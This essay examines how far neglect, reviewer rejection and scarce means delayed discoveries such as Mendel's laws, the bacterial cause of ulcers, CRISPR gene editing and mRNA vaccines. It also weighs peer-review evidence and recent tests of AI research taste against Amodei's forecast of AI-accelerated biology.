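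The statistical half of this argument is weak. Mendel's arithmetic is mostly counting and dividing, and Johann Dzierzon, a beekeeping priest in nearby Silesia, had reported in the 1850s that hybrid queens produce German and Italian drones in equal numbers. The idea that traits separate in hybrids was not strange either. Naudin won a prize from the French Academy of Sciences for work on hybrids that explained this separation by differences between the sex cells, though he gave no ratios.

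The chromosome theory came too late to explain the rediscovery of Mendel's work in 1900. According to *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life*, Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton linked chromosomes to heredity only in 1902 and 1903. William Bateson, who did most to establish Mendel's work in Britain, accepted that traits separate in the germ cells but did not believe that material particles were responsible, and rejected the chromosome theory. So biologists could accept Mendel's law without the link that Stent thought was missing.

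Cell research probably helped less directly. In 1883 August Weismann argued that the cells which form eggs and sperm are independent of the rest of the body, which drew attention to what those cells carry. In 1889 de Vries proposed that separate material particles represent an organism's individual qualities. Someone who already held that view would be looking for traits that separate cleanly, and Mendel's paper described such traits. The work of the 1880s gave biologists a reason to care about Mendel's ratio, although they could have seen it without a microscope.

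Historians such as Olby and Brannigan argue that Mendel's contemporaries read the paper as a study of hybrids, which is largely how he wrote it. This explanation fits the record better. According to *Mendel and Darwin*, whether crossing could produce new species was one of the most heavily researched topics of his lifetime. Mendel said he was looking for a law of how hybrids form and develop. He discussed hybrids that breed true and so "attain the status of new species", and used his last pages to discuss earlier attempts to turn one species into another. He never announced a general law of inheritance. For a reader interested in hybrids and the origin of new species, Focke's summary was fair.

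Van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis (2018), in *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*, trace Mendel's motives to practical breeding instead. They may be right, but Mendel's readers had only his paper to judge by.

By 1900 some readers had a different question in mind, which was whether evolution works through small, continuous differences or sudden jumps. Bateson was in a bitter dispute over this with the statisticians Karl Pearson and Raphael Weldon, and traits that stayed distinct in crosses were the kind of evidence he wanted. In July 1899, before he knew of Mendel, he had told an audience that breeders must count how many offspring resemble each parent, one trait at a time.

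### Would ten times as many readers have helped?

The best argument that more readers would have started genetics earlier is that anyone with a garden, some pea varieties and a few summers could have repeated Mendel's main cross in 1867. Schmalhausen's thesis also shows that a reader in the 1870s could understand the paper. Of the six people known to have discussed it in print or by letter before 1890, he is the only one who clearly seems to have understood it. If that proportion held, ten times as many readers would have included about ten who understood it, and one of them might well have repeated the crosses.

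Schmalhausen found Mendel's paper after finishing his own research, mentioned it in an appendix and did not pursue it further. Correns read it in 1896, when he was already crossing plants, but it made no lasting impression on him. Ten times as many hybrid specialists might mostly have produced more summaries like Focke's.

Other people with similar data also failed to see what it meant. Darwin crossed normal snapdragons with a form that has unusually regular flowers, and in the second generation he counted 88 normal plants, 37 of the unusual form and 2 in between. He attributed this to competing tendencies of different strengths. Reading Mendel would not have been enough for Darwin, because his sample was small and he would have needed to grow more plants. Leaving out the two intermediates, a true three-to-one ratio would produce a deviation at least this large about one time in four, and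 two to one fits his numbers slightly better. De Vries, by contrast, had all the data he needed in 1899 and lacked only the interpretation. His 4,259 maize seeds clearly rule out two to one and fit three to one well.

Mendel's paper might not have persuaded Darwin anyway. Darwin objected to Naudin's similar theory because it could not explain why the traits of distant ancestors sometimes reappear, and Brannigan sees no reason why he would have judged Mendel's more favorably.

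Ten times as many readers of Mendel's paper would probably have started genetics somewhat earlier, perhaps in the 1880s, when heredity was becoming a subject in its own right. A start in 1866 seems much less likely. Readers who came to the paper with a new question and were willing to plant peas would have helped far more than extra readers of the usual kind.

In the title of a 1970 note, quoted by van Raan and Winnink, Garfield asked whether scientists would have ignored Mendel if the Science Citation Index had existed 100 years earlier. In a 2005 email, he wrote that he had pointed out "the mythology about Mendel's work" in the note, and that the historian Conway Zirkle had done the detective work. Mendel cited the leading hybrid researchers, so readers using the index to look up later citations of their work would have found him. But those readers already had Focke's book, and most of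 them would have wanted to know about hybrids.

An index might have done more for readers outside that circle. De Vries said he found Mendel's paper through a bibliography by the American horticulturist Liberty Hyde Bailey, who had copied the reference from Focke. In another account, a friend sent de Vries a copy in 1900. If de Vries's account is right, the reference reached him even though Bailey had not read the paper.

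### What Mendel added

Despite his fame, Mendel may have done little to speed up genetics. If de Vries, Correns and Tschermak had all reached his law independently, biology after 1900 would have gone much the same way without his work, and his paper would have changed only who got the credit. Neglected discoveries that several people later make again generally raise the same doubt. The first version had little effect at the time because it was neglected, and the repeats suggest that science could soon have done without it.

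Doubts about the rediscoverers' independence strengthen the case that Mendel's paper contributed to the discovery in 1900. De Vries may have needed it to see the pattern in his own counts, and if so, it gave him that as well as data more striking than any of the three had. It probably saved them a few years at most, because Tschermak had seen the ratio, Correns may have had the explanation as well, and Bateson was already calling for the right experiment.

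The 34 years between publication and rediscovery are an upper limit on how long biologists overlooked Mendel's paper, because for much of that time few of them were asking the question it answered. By 1889 de Vries had a theory that made the paper relevant, and Bailey sent him the bibliography in 1892, so better reading could have saved him about a decade. The delay in reaching the idea itself may have been longer. By 1824 English growers had reported that one form of a pea trait can hide the other in a cross and that both return in the next generation, but Mendel didn't publish the ratio until 42 years later.

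## Ideas that reviewers and colleagues turned down

Hardly anyone who read Mendel's paper objected to it, but other discoveries have met open disbelief. The best-known modern case is the finding that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most ulcers in the stomach and duodenum (the first part of the small intestine). Until the 1980s, doctors blamed stomach acid and prescribed drugs to reduce it. The ulcers healed but usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs.

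### Ulcers, 1979 to 1994

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1979 | Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, sees curved bacteria in a sample of inflamed stomach lining |
| April 1982 | Warren and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, grow the bacterium |
| Early 1983 | The Gastroenterological Society of Australia turns down Marshall's abstract for its annual meeting |
| June 1983 | *The Lancet* prints a letter from each of them |
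| June 1984 | *The Lancet* publishes their full paper on 100 patients |
| December 1988 | Marshall and colleagues publish a trial of treatment in Perth |
| 1993 | An Austrian team publishes a trial with a more effective drug combination |
| February 1994 | A panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommends antibiotics for infected ulcer patients |

Disbelief caused little of the delay in the first three years. Marshall joined Warren only in 1981, and their early cultures failed because the laboratory threw the plates away after two days, too soon for such a slow-growing bacterium to appear. It appeared when a plate stayed in the incubator over the Easter holiday.

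The society's rejection caused a delay of only a few months, since the letters came out that June. Specialists remained doubtful for much longer, with good reason. The 1984 paper showed that nearly all patients with duodenal ulcers carried the bacterium, but many people without ulcers carried it too, and bacteria might settle in tissue that is already damaged. Marshall drank a culture in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer, which answered only part of the objection.

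To settle the question, researchers had to kill the bacteria and see whether the ulcers returned. In the Perth trial, 100 patients took either a standard acid blocker or a bismuth compound, each with an antibiotic or a placebo, and were followed for about a year after treatment. Ulcers returned in 84% of the patients who were still infected and in 21% of those who were not. Even the best treatment cleared the infection in only 70% of patients, so doctors were also waiting for better drugs. In the Austrian trial, ulcers returned within a year in 8% of patients who took two antibiotics with an acid blocker and in 86% of those who took the acid blocker with a placebo.

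Nearly ten years passed between the full paper and the NIH panel. A trial with a year of follow-up takes perhaps three years to organise, run and publish, and cautious doctors would have wanted a second trial with better drugs. Two consecutive trials starting in 1984 would have finished around 1990. By this rough estimate, trials account for six of the ten years and disbelief for four. Disbelief's share would be larger if several hospitals could have run trials at the same time. The physician Kimball Atwood argues in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004) that medicine accepted the idea about as fast as the evidence justified. More thinking might have got the trials started sooner, but each patient would still have needed a year of follow-up.

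### How well journals sort

Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005, and other laureates had similar difficulties. In *Rejecting and Resisting Nobel Class Discoveries* (2009), Juan Miguel Campanario collected accounts from 24 laureates who had trouble with editors or referees over their prize-winning work, and from 19 who met resistance from other scientists. Journals also turned down important early papers on CRISPR and messenger RNA.

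Rejection does not always delay a discovery much. In 1937 *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's letter on the citric acid cycle, the reactions by which cells release energy from food, because it already had weeks of letters waiting. Krebs published in another journal the same year. Lists such as Campanario's also leave out the ideas that deserved to fail, as do collections of neglected discoveries.

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62. Of the 946 they rejected, 757 eventually appeared in other journals, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014). The three journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that were later cited most. Editors at one or more of them had rejected 12 of the top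 15 without sending them to reviewers.

The journals accepted so few papers that they could easily have missed all of the top 14 by chance. A random pick of 62 of the 819 eventually published papers would miss all 14 about one time in three. Even if accepted papers were twice as likely as rejected ones to reach the top, the journals would still have missed all 14 about one time in eight. So the editors were not especially good at spotting the very best papers, but the result does not show that they were biased against them. Fiona Godlee, who then edited the *British Medical Journal*, added that an excellent biotechnology study may be unsuitable for a clinical journal.

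New Things Under the Sun's *What does peer review know?* reports that none of the highly cited papers took more than 500 days to come out elsewhere. That is much shorter than the delays in the sleeping-beauty data, which lasted decades.

*The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* gives a more complete tally for 507 submissions to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*.

| Decision | Cited more than expected for the journal | Cited less, or never published | Share that did well |
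|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 73 | 55 | 57% |
| Rejected | 92 | 287 | 24% |

Accepted papers succeeded more than twice as often as rejected ones, so the editors and reviewers clearly had some skill at picking good papers. But they rejected about three papers for each one they accepted, so more than half of the successes were among the rejects. If the journal had accepted everything, it would have published 92 more good papers and 287 more weak ones.

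Accepted papers may collect more citations partly because a respected journal brings readers. Card and DellaVigna tested this with about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals in economics, where researchers often post drafts before publication. New Things Under the Sun reports that rejected papers with better reviews still received more citations than other rejected papers, so reviewers were responding to something in the papers themselves.

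Journals in other fields show a similar pattern. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that papers rejected by a social simulation journal and later published elsewhere averaged 13.7 citations, while the journal's own articles averaged 34.4. More than half of the rejected manuscripts ended up in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* finds that previously rejected papers fell short of the average paper in the journals that finally accepted them, by about the same amount whether editors had rejected them before or after review.

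Much of this sorting happens before any reviewer sees the paper. The University of Vermont reports that editors at *Science* reject about 80% of submissions at that stage. It is unclear whether editors do this well. The three journals in Siler's study rejected most of the submissions that later became the most cited before sending them to reviewers. But at the journals studied in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, decisions made before review distinguished highly cited manuscripts from the rest better than decisions made after it.

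### What saying yes more often would cost

Leniency is a bigger problem for funders than for journals, because accepting a weak proposal may waste years of laboratory work, while accepting a weak paper wastes some pages and readers' time.

In 2009, a US economic stimulus law gave the NIH money for projects that it would normally have refused, which created something close to an experiment. Park, Lee and Kim compared these projects with ordinary ones. According to New Things Under the Sun, an ordinary grant had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the most cited 5% from all the grants, while a stimulus grant had a 4% chance.

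The loss is real, but a funder with money to spare would still get more than half as many top papers per grant by going further down the list. The return would presumably fall the further down it went, since the stimulus money probably went to the better rejected proposals. Li and Agha studied more than 100,000 funded NIH grants and found that reviewers' scores were most informative at the very top. A proposal with the best score was about twice as likely as one at the tenth percentile to lead to a one-in-a-thousand paper.

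Reviewers therefore judge merit better than chance, but not much better. Like Cole's study of physicists, these studies measure merit by citations, so rejecting a paper like Mendel's would count as a correct decision.

### When a leading scientist dies

Besides leading to rejected manuscripts, resistance may keep some researchers from ever trying an idea because they expect a powerful colleague to dislike it. Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, wrote that new truths gain acceptance because their opponents eventually die.

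Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. Of the 12,935 elite researchers on their list, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still scientifically active, at a median age of 61. They identified the subfields each of the 452 had been working in, using the words and keywords of papers rather than citations, and compared them with similar subfields whose elite researchers had lived.

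After a star scientist died, their collaborators published far less in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more on average. Many of these other scientists were new to the area. They drew on a different body of literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars blocked rivals during their lifetimes by controlling money and journals, as Planck's version would suggest. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because challenging such an accomplished person looked unpromising. Control mattered more after the star's death, when fewer newcomers entered subfields where the star's collaborators could limit access to grants or publication. Fewer also entered subfields that were closely knit around a few techniques.

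The effect is modest, and the delay that Azoulay and colleagues found does not appear in rejection records, because the missing papers were never written. The result does not mean that biology would do better without its stars, whose own contributions were very large. Nor does it show that older scientists cling to refuted theories. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolution. They also warn against applying the result to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

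The new work came largely from outside the subfields, although they already had plenty of able people. This bears on whether more thinking speeds discovery.

### More papers and the same number of readers

A paper that gets past editors and rivals still has to compete for readers. Zhao and colleagues list information overload among the proposed causes of delayed recognition, and some evidence suggests that the problem grows with the size of a field.

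In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations, and the less cited half received about 44%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the less cited half a little over 20%. In large fields the list of most cited papers also changed less from year to year.

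Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many new papers rely on well-known ones. It is then hard for a new idea to gain a following gradually, because too few people read it closely at any one time. Their evidence does not prove that discovery slowed. Large fields also tend to be older and have more classics to cite, and people may cite a classic out of courtesy while getting their ideas from newer work. Still, if the explanation is even partly right, publishing many more good papers could delay the recognition of new ideas.

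AI is already increasing the number of papers. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), estimated that researchers who took up AI writing tools went on to post between about a third and 60% more papers, depending on the repository. Polished prose also stopped being a useful sign of quality, so busy reviewers lost one of their shortcuts. In October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped taking review and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to produce. Reviewers use AI too. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, judged that AI had written 21% of the reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026.

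It is less settled whether AI narrows what scientists study. In a study of 41 million papers, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, but that research using AI covers a range of topics about 5% narrower. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta attributes this to research that uses AI favoring problems that already have plenty of data.

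A 5% narrowing is small, and most of the AI in those papers was specialised software for prediction and classification rather than language models. Kusumegi and colleagues found signs of the opposite effect among users of language models, who cited more varied literature, including more books and more little-cited work. Both results could be true, because a method that needs a lot of data can only be used on topics that have it, while a good search tool can help scientists find obscure papers on any topic.

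### Whether AI can do the sorting

AI systems can also read papers, so the number of readers can grow. The harder part is picking out the papers worth a second look, about one for every 800 others in van Raan and Winnink's medical data. An AI reader that judged each sleeping paper correctly 77% of the time, whether the paper was good or bad, would pick out most of the good ones, but also 184 of every 800 bad ones. Only about one in 240 of its picks would be worth a second look. At 60% accuracy, about one in 530 would be, and at 99%, one in nine. Such picks help only where each one takes little effort to check.

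*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge research before anyone has done it. A model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. They scored the proposals alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident of a clear difference. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the weakest on 41%.

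Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure of 77% applies to pairs selected because someone found them easy to tell apart. Before discussion, and without any filtering for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

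When two proposals answered the same question, the models tended to prefer the more direct answer, although both they and the researchers had instructions not to focus on directness. This bias seems to explain part of the models' trouble. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points. A bias this consistent may be easy to correct. Longer reasoning also raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

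AI did much better in a different kind of test. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI research and let them design successive experiments. A separate AI did the programming for the models, so that coding skill would not decide the outcome. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best expert's score with less than half the computing power, a 2.3-fold advantage (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4). It cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The test measures one part of what forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

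The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In Sherburn's test, somebody else has chosen the problem, and each experiment soon shows whether the last choice was good. In the test by Baig and colleagues, the model must choose without feedback. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same difference in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

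Choosing among neglected papers is closer to choosing a question, and the tests of that skill reward agreement with other scientists, which is a serious flaw where delayed recognition is concerned. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature up to 2025 and scored their proposals by how closely they matched what researchers published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but did far worse on concrete approaches. Even a good proposal would score badly, though, if everyone else would overlook it for 30 years. *TastyBench* has a similar problem. It tests how well models predict how quickly papers will gain citations, which they do poorly, and its developers suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of good taste.

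Djajadikerta fears that AI systems will build this conformity into science. A system that generates thousands of ideas has to rank them, and the obvious criteria are agreement with established results and success in simulated peer review. An idea that changes a whole field would do badly on both, as it might with human reviewers. The most cited of the papers that Siler's three journals rejected were published elsewhere within 500 days, perhaps because other editors judged them differently. If many laboratories relied on the same few models, an author turned down by one reviewer would gain little by trying another.

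A better test would be to have a model predict, using only the literature up to 1990, say, which neglected papers scientists would later take up. The model's training data would also have to stop at 1990, because later data would contain the answers.

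## CRISPR and messenger RNA vaccines

Amodei bases his forecast for biology partly on discoveries that he thinks could have come earlier. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things. He argues that many more talented, creative researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more, so AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. His examples of delayed discoveries are CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists now use to edit genes, and vaccines made of messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery.

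### Why Amodei expects a tenfold gain

Amodei gives three reasons why more thinking could speed discovery. First, a tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Second, many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. Third, successful projects often began as small efforts or afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to matter more than large budgets. He adds that most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could work at once.

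Repeated success may reflect skill, but it also brings money, staff and early news of other people's results. The third reason is weaker still, because small projects far outnumber large ones and would produce many of the successes even if money helped a lot. The claim about lateness is the easiest to check, because both of his examples have well-documented histories.

Amodei also lists five things that would limit even a very intelligent AI:

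- The outside world has its own speed, which affects experiments, hardware and communication with people.
- Some questions need data that nobody has.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that extra intelligence barely improves predictions about them.
- Laws, ethics, institutions and habits restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

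In biology he expects the first three to matter most, with human constraints becoming important in clinical trials. He guesses the gain will be at least tenfold. He is open to a much larger one, even 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one. He argues that experiments and equipment need some minimum number of rounds because researchers learn things from them that nobody can deduce.

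### CRISPR, 1987 to 2013

Many bacteria keep short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between copies of a repeated sequence in their genomes. The cell copies a spacer into RNA, which guides a cutting protein to matching DNA if the virus returns. Biologists can give the protein a different RNA guide to cut a chosen gene in a plant, animal or human cell, and the cell's repair of the cut can alter the gene.

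Yoshizumi Ishino's team in Japan came across the repeats in 1987 while studying an unrelated gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018) argue that the repeats' function could hardly have been predicted at the time, because so little DNA sequence was available, especially from viruses and other mobile DNA. Ishino is judging his own missed opportunity, but later data support this view. Even in 2003, only about one spacer in 50 matched any known sequence. His five repeats enclosed four spacers, so at that rate he would have had about an 8% chance of finding even one match in the 2003 databases.

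In 1992 Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe. When he and his colleagues put extra copies into a related species, fewer cells survived. They wrongly concluded that the repeats helped to share out DNA when cells divide. In *The discovery of CRISPR in archaea and bacteria*, Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera now suggest that the extra repeats may have picked up spacers from the cell's own chromosome, causing the immune system to attack the chromosome. If so, Mojica's team had seen CRISPR immunity at work by 1995 but could not have recognised it.

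The first complete genome of a free-living organism appeared that year, and 26 microbial genomes were public by the end of the century. Mojica could not get grants for his work on the repeats and had little laboratory space, so he turned to computers. By 2000 his group had found the repeats in 20 species. He also kept searching public databases for matches to the spacers, without success until August 2003, when one matched a virus that infects many strains of *E. coli* but not the strain carrying the spacer.

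Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* reports that Mojica then checked 4,500 spacers and found 88 that resembled known sequences. Two-thirds of these came from viruses or from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. Mojica had made the same search before, so most of the delay came from a lack of data rather than from not having thought to look.

Other researchers reached the same conclusion at about the same time. Christine Pourcel and Gilles Vergnaud, who worked on plague samples for the French defence ministry, found viral DNA in the spacers, as did Alexander Bolotin at a French agricultural institute. By late 2004 Philippe Horvath, who was trying to protect a food company's dairy cultures from viruses, had noticed that certain spacers were associated with resistance. Nobody had made the connection in the 16 years before Mojica's search. García-Martínez, Maldonado and colleagues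 (2018), in *The CRISPR conundrum*, link the breakthrough to the growing supply of viral, plasmid and bacterial sequences, which would also explain why several groups made it at about the same time.

Journals did delay this step. Four rejected Mojica's paper, which appeared in February 2005, 18 months after the discovery. The editor at *Nature* thought the main idea was already known, and another journal considered the paper insufficiently novel and important. Four journals also rejected Vergnaud's paper, and at least one rejected Bolotin's. Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera attribute their own difficulty to a lack of solid experimental evidence.

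Mojica had tried to get that evidence, but his experiments in *E. coli* gave erratic results. Biologists later learned that a protein usually keeps the system switched off in common laboratory strains. Horvath and his collaborators worked with a better organism, a bacterium used to make yogurt. They exposed it to viruses and reported in 2007 that the survivors had gained new spacers copied from those viruses.

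In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that CRISPR attacks DNA, not RNA as some biologists had expected. They also predicted that it could be useful outside bacteria and applied for a patent covering gene editing, but later abandoned the application because they had too little experimental proof. The idea of editing genes with CRISPR came less than four years after the first papers on its function. For most of the 25 years that Amodei writes it took people to see this use, nobody knew that CRISPR repeats belonged to an immune system.

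Biologists still had to identify the system's components. In 2010 Sylvain Moineau's group showed exactly where the protein Cas9 cuts DNA. They could see the cuts because they had found a strain in which the system worked unusually slowly. Emmanuelle Charpentier had already identified a stretch of DNA near the repeats as a possible source of an unknown RNA, but could not easily follow it up. Jörg Vogel's new method of sequencing all the RNA in a microbe revealed the unknown RNA, and in 2011 he and Charpentier reported that CRISPR needed this second RNA. The same year, Virginijus Siksnys's group moved the whole system into a distant species and showed that Cas9 was the only protein it needed to attack DNA.

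In 2012 two groups programmed Cas9 to cut chosen DNA in a test tube. Siksnys submitted his paper to *Cell* on 6 April. The journal rejected it six days later, and it came out elsewhere in September. Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna submitted theirs to *Science* on 8 June, and it appeared online on 28 June. The rejection may have deprived Siksnys of a good deal of credit, but it can hardly have delayed the field by more than a few weeks.

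Feng Zhang in Boston had started work on human cells in February 2011, right after hearing a talk on CRISPR. His first version had a modest effect within two months, and he spent the next year improving it. For example, the Cas9 he began with clumped together in one part of the cell nucleus, so he switched to Cas9 from another bacterium. Zhang and George Church each published results showing successful editing in January 2013, and three more groups reported cutting or altering genes in animal or human cells later that month.

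Lander's history needs some care as a source. Vence points out in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* that Lander led an institute with a stake in a CRISPR patent dispute and that his article did not disclose this. Genotopia's *A Whig History of CRISPR* accuses him of playing down Doudna and Charpentier. These objections affect the division of credit more than the length of the delays, most of which can be calculated from publication dates. Zhang's progress in 2011 is an exception because it was unpublished.

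The table divides the delay into time spent waiting for an idea, for recognition and for the necessary means, which here include data and the time experiments take. These divisions are rough judgements.

| Stage | Years | Idea | Notice | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–95: repeats known, few sequences to compare | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1995–2003: genomes accumulate until spacers match viruses | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
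| 2003–05: journals reject the finding | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2005–07: experiments show immunity | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2007–08: CRISPR found to attack DNA; editing proposed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2008–13: parts found, then editing in human cells | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **25.5** | **3** | **3** | **19.5** |

The estimate allows two years for an idea before 2003 because a search of every available spacer might have succeeded by about 2001. Before he tested it, Marraffini was convinced that CRISPR must cut DNA, so someone might have proposed editing a year sooner. Zhang started about two years after the proposal was published. Some of that delay counts as neglect, although anyone who began in 2009 would have lacked the second RNA.

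A lack of ideas or notice accounts for 6 of the 25.5 years on these figures, just under a quarter. A reader more sympathetic to Amodei could raise this to 10 years by assuming that someone could have matched the spacers in 1999 and by attributing more of the years after 2007 to slow thinking.

### Messenger RNA vaccines, 1984 to 2020

An mRNA vaccine makes the body's cells produce a viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. Its developers needed a way to manufacture mRNA, a carrier to get it into cells, and a way to stop the body from treating it as an infection.

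In 1978, researchers used small fatty bubbles called liposomes to get mRNA into mouse and human cells, but they had to purify the mRNA from living tissue. In 1984, Paul Krieg, Douglas Melton and others at Harvard made working mRNA with an enzyme taken from a virus. Dolgin (2021), in *Who Should Get the Nobel Prize For mRNA Covid Vaccine Development?*, reports that Krieg and Melton saw mRNA mainly as a research tool. Harvard did not patent the method, and the researchers gave their materials to a laboratory supplier in return for modest royalties and a case of champagne. In January 1988, Robert Malone, a graduate student in California who had mixed mRNA with a new kind of positively charged fat, wrote in his notes that it might be possible to "treat RNA as a drug". The gap of about four years between the Harvard method and Malone's note is the clearest example, in the history of either CRISPR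 or mRNA vaccines, of progress waiting for an idea.

By 1990 researchers had shown that mRNA injected into mice made their muscles produce protein, and by 1993 a team at the French company Transgène had used mRNA to provoke an immune response against influenza in mice. Companies then lost interest. Merck had tried to develop an influenza vaccine but gave up on mRNA because it was expensive and difficult to manufacture. Pierre Meulien, who led the work at Transgène, thought he needed at least €100 million and did not ask his employers for that much. The company's patent later lapsed. Funders rejected so many of Katalin Karikó's grant applications that in 1995 the University of Pennsylvania made her choose between leaving and accepting a demotion with a pay cut.

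Karikó's work met the sort of delay Amodei has in mind, but those who rejected mRNA had reasonable doubts. The available carriers caused side effects in animals, and laboratory-made mRNA set off inflammation for reasons nobody yet understood. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), Karikó and her colleague Drew Weissman at first thought it useful that their mRNA activated immune cells, because activated cells are better at training other parts of the immune system.

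Immunologists worked out in the early 2000s which sensors in human cells detect foreign RNA. Karikó and Weissman noticed that mammalian RNA, which carries many small chemical changes, did not trigger an immune response, while bacterial and laboratory-made RNA did. In 2005 they reported that replacing uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks, with a modified form such as pseudouridine prevented this response. Chemists had known of pseudouridine since 1951. In principle someone could have tried it in mRNA years earlier, but the reason to try it became clear only shortly before Karikó and Weissman did.

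Few scientists saw the medical value of their result. In 2007 their company received a US government grant of $97,396, while the founders of the German firm BioNTech raised €150 million for mRNA work. Investors were therefore willing to fund mRNA, but this discovery attracted little money. In February 2010 the University of Pennsylvania sold exclusive rights to the patents for $300,000. Seven months later Derrick Rossi used modified mRNA to turn skin cells into cells resembling embryonic stem cells. His work attracted wide attention and led to the founding of Moderna.

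Earlier recognition would have saved less than those five years, because a good carrier was not ready either. From the late 1990s, Pieter Cullis and his companies in Vancouver developed lipid nanoparticles, tiny fat bubbles, to deliver a different kind of RNA that silences genes. Their fats have a positive charge in acid, which helps them trap RNA during manufacture, but lose that charge in the body, which makes them less toxic. Companies then screened large numbers of such fats to find better ones. Two of Cullis's companies turned to mRNA in 2012, after a gene-silencing drug had shown promise in trials. More interest in mRNA after 2005 might have led them to do so a few years earlier.

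Modified mRNA may not have been essential. CureVac, another German company, reduced the uridine in its COVID-19 vaccine instead of modifying it, and the vaccine protected people much less well than Moderna's and BioNTech's. Some researchers take this as proof that the modification matters. Others point out that purity and other features also affect how well a vaccine works. If they are right, the neglect of the 2005 paper explains less of the delay and the wait for a carrier explains more.

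Vaccine designers also needed the right target. The spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells changes shape easily, and antibodies work best against the shape it has before entry. By 2017 researchers working on an earlier coronavirus had found that two small changes could hold the spike in that shape, and both mRNA vaccines of 2020 used them. Moderna had a design within two days of the release of the new virus's genetic sequence, according to Maclean's. Manufacturing and testing took most of the rest of the year. Amodei puts the time to approval at nine months and thinks two months would have been enough. Most of that reduction would have to come from different rules and trial methods, since the design was already finished.

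| Stage | Years | Idea | Notice | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–88: from synthetic mRNA to using it as a drug | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1988–93: tests in mice | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1993–2005: support lacking; cause of inflammation found | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2005–12: modified mRNA neglected; carriers improved | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2012–19: carriers adapted, early human trials, spike stabilised | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
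| 2019–20: design, manufacture and trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **36** | **5** | **9** | **22** |

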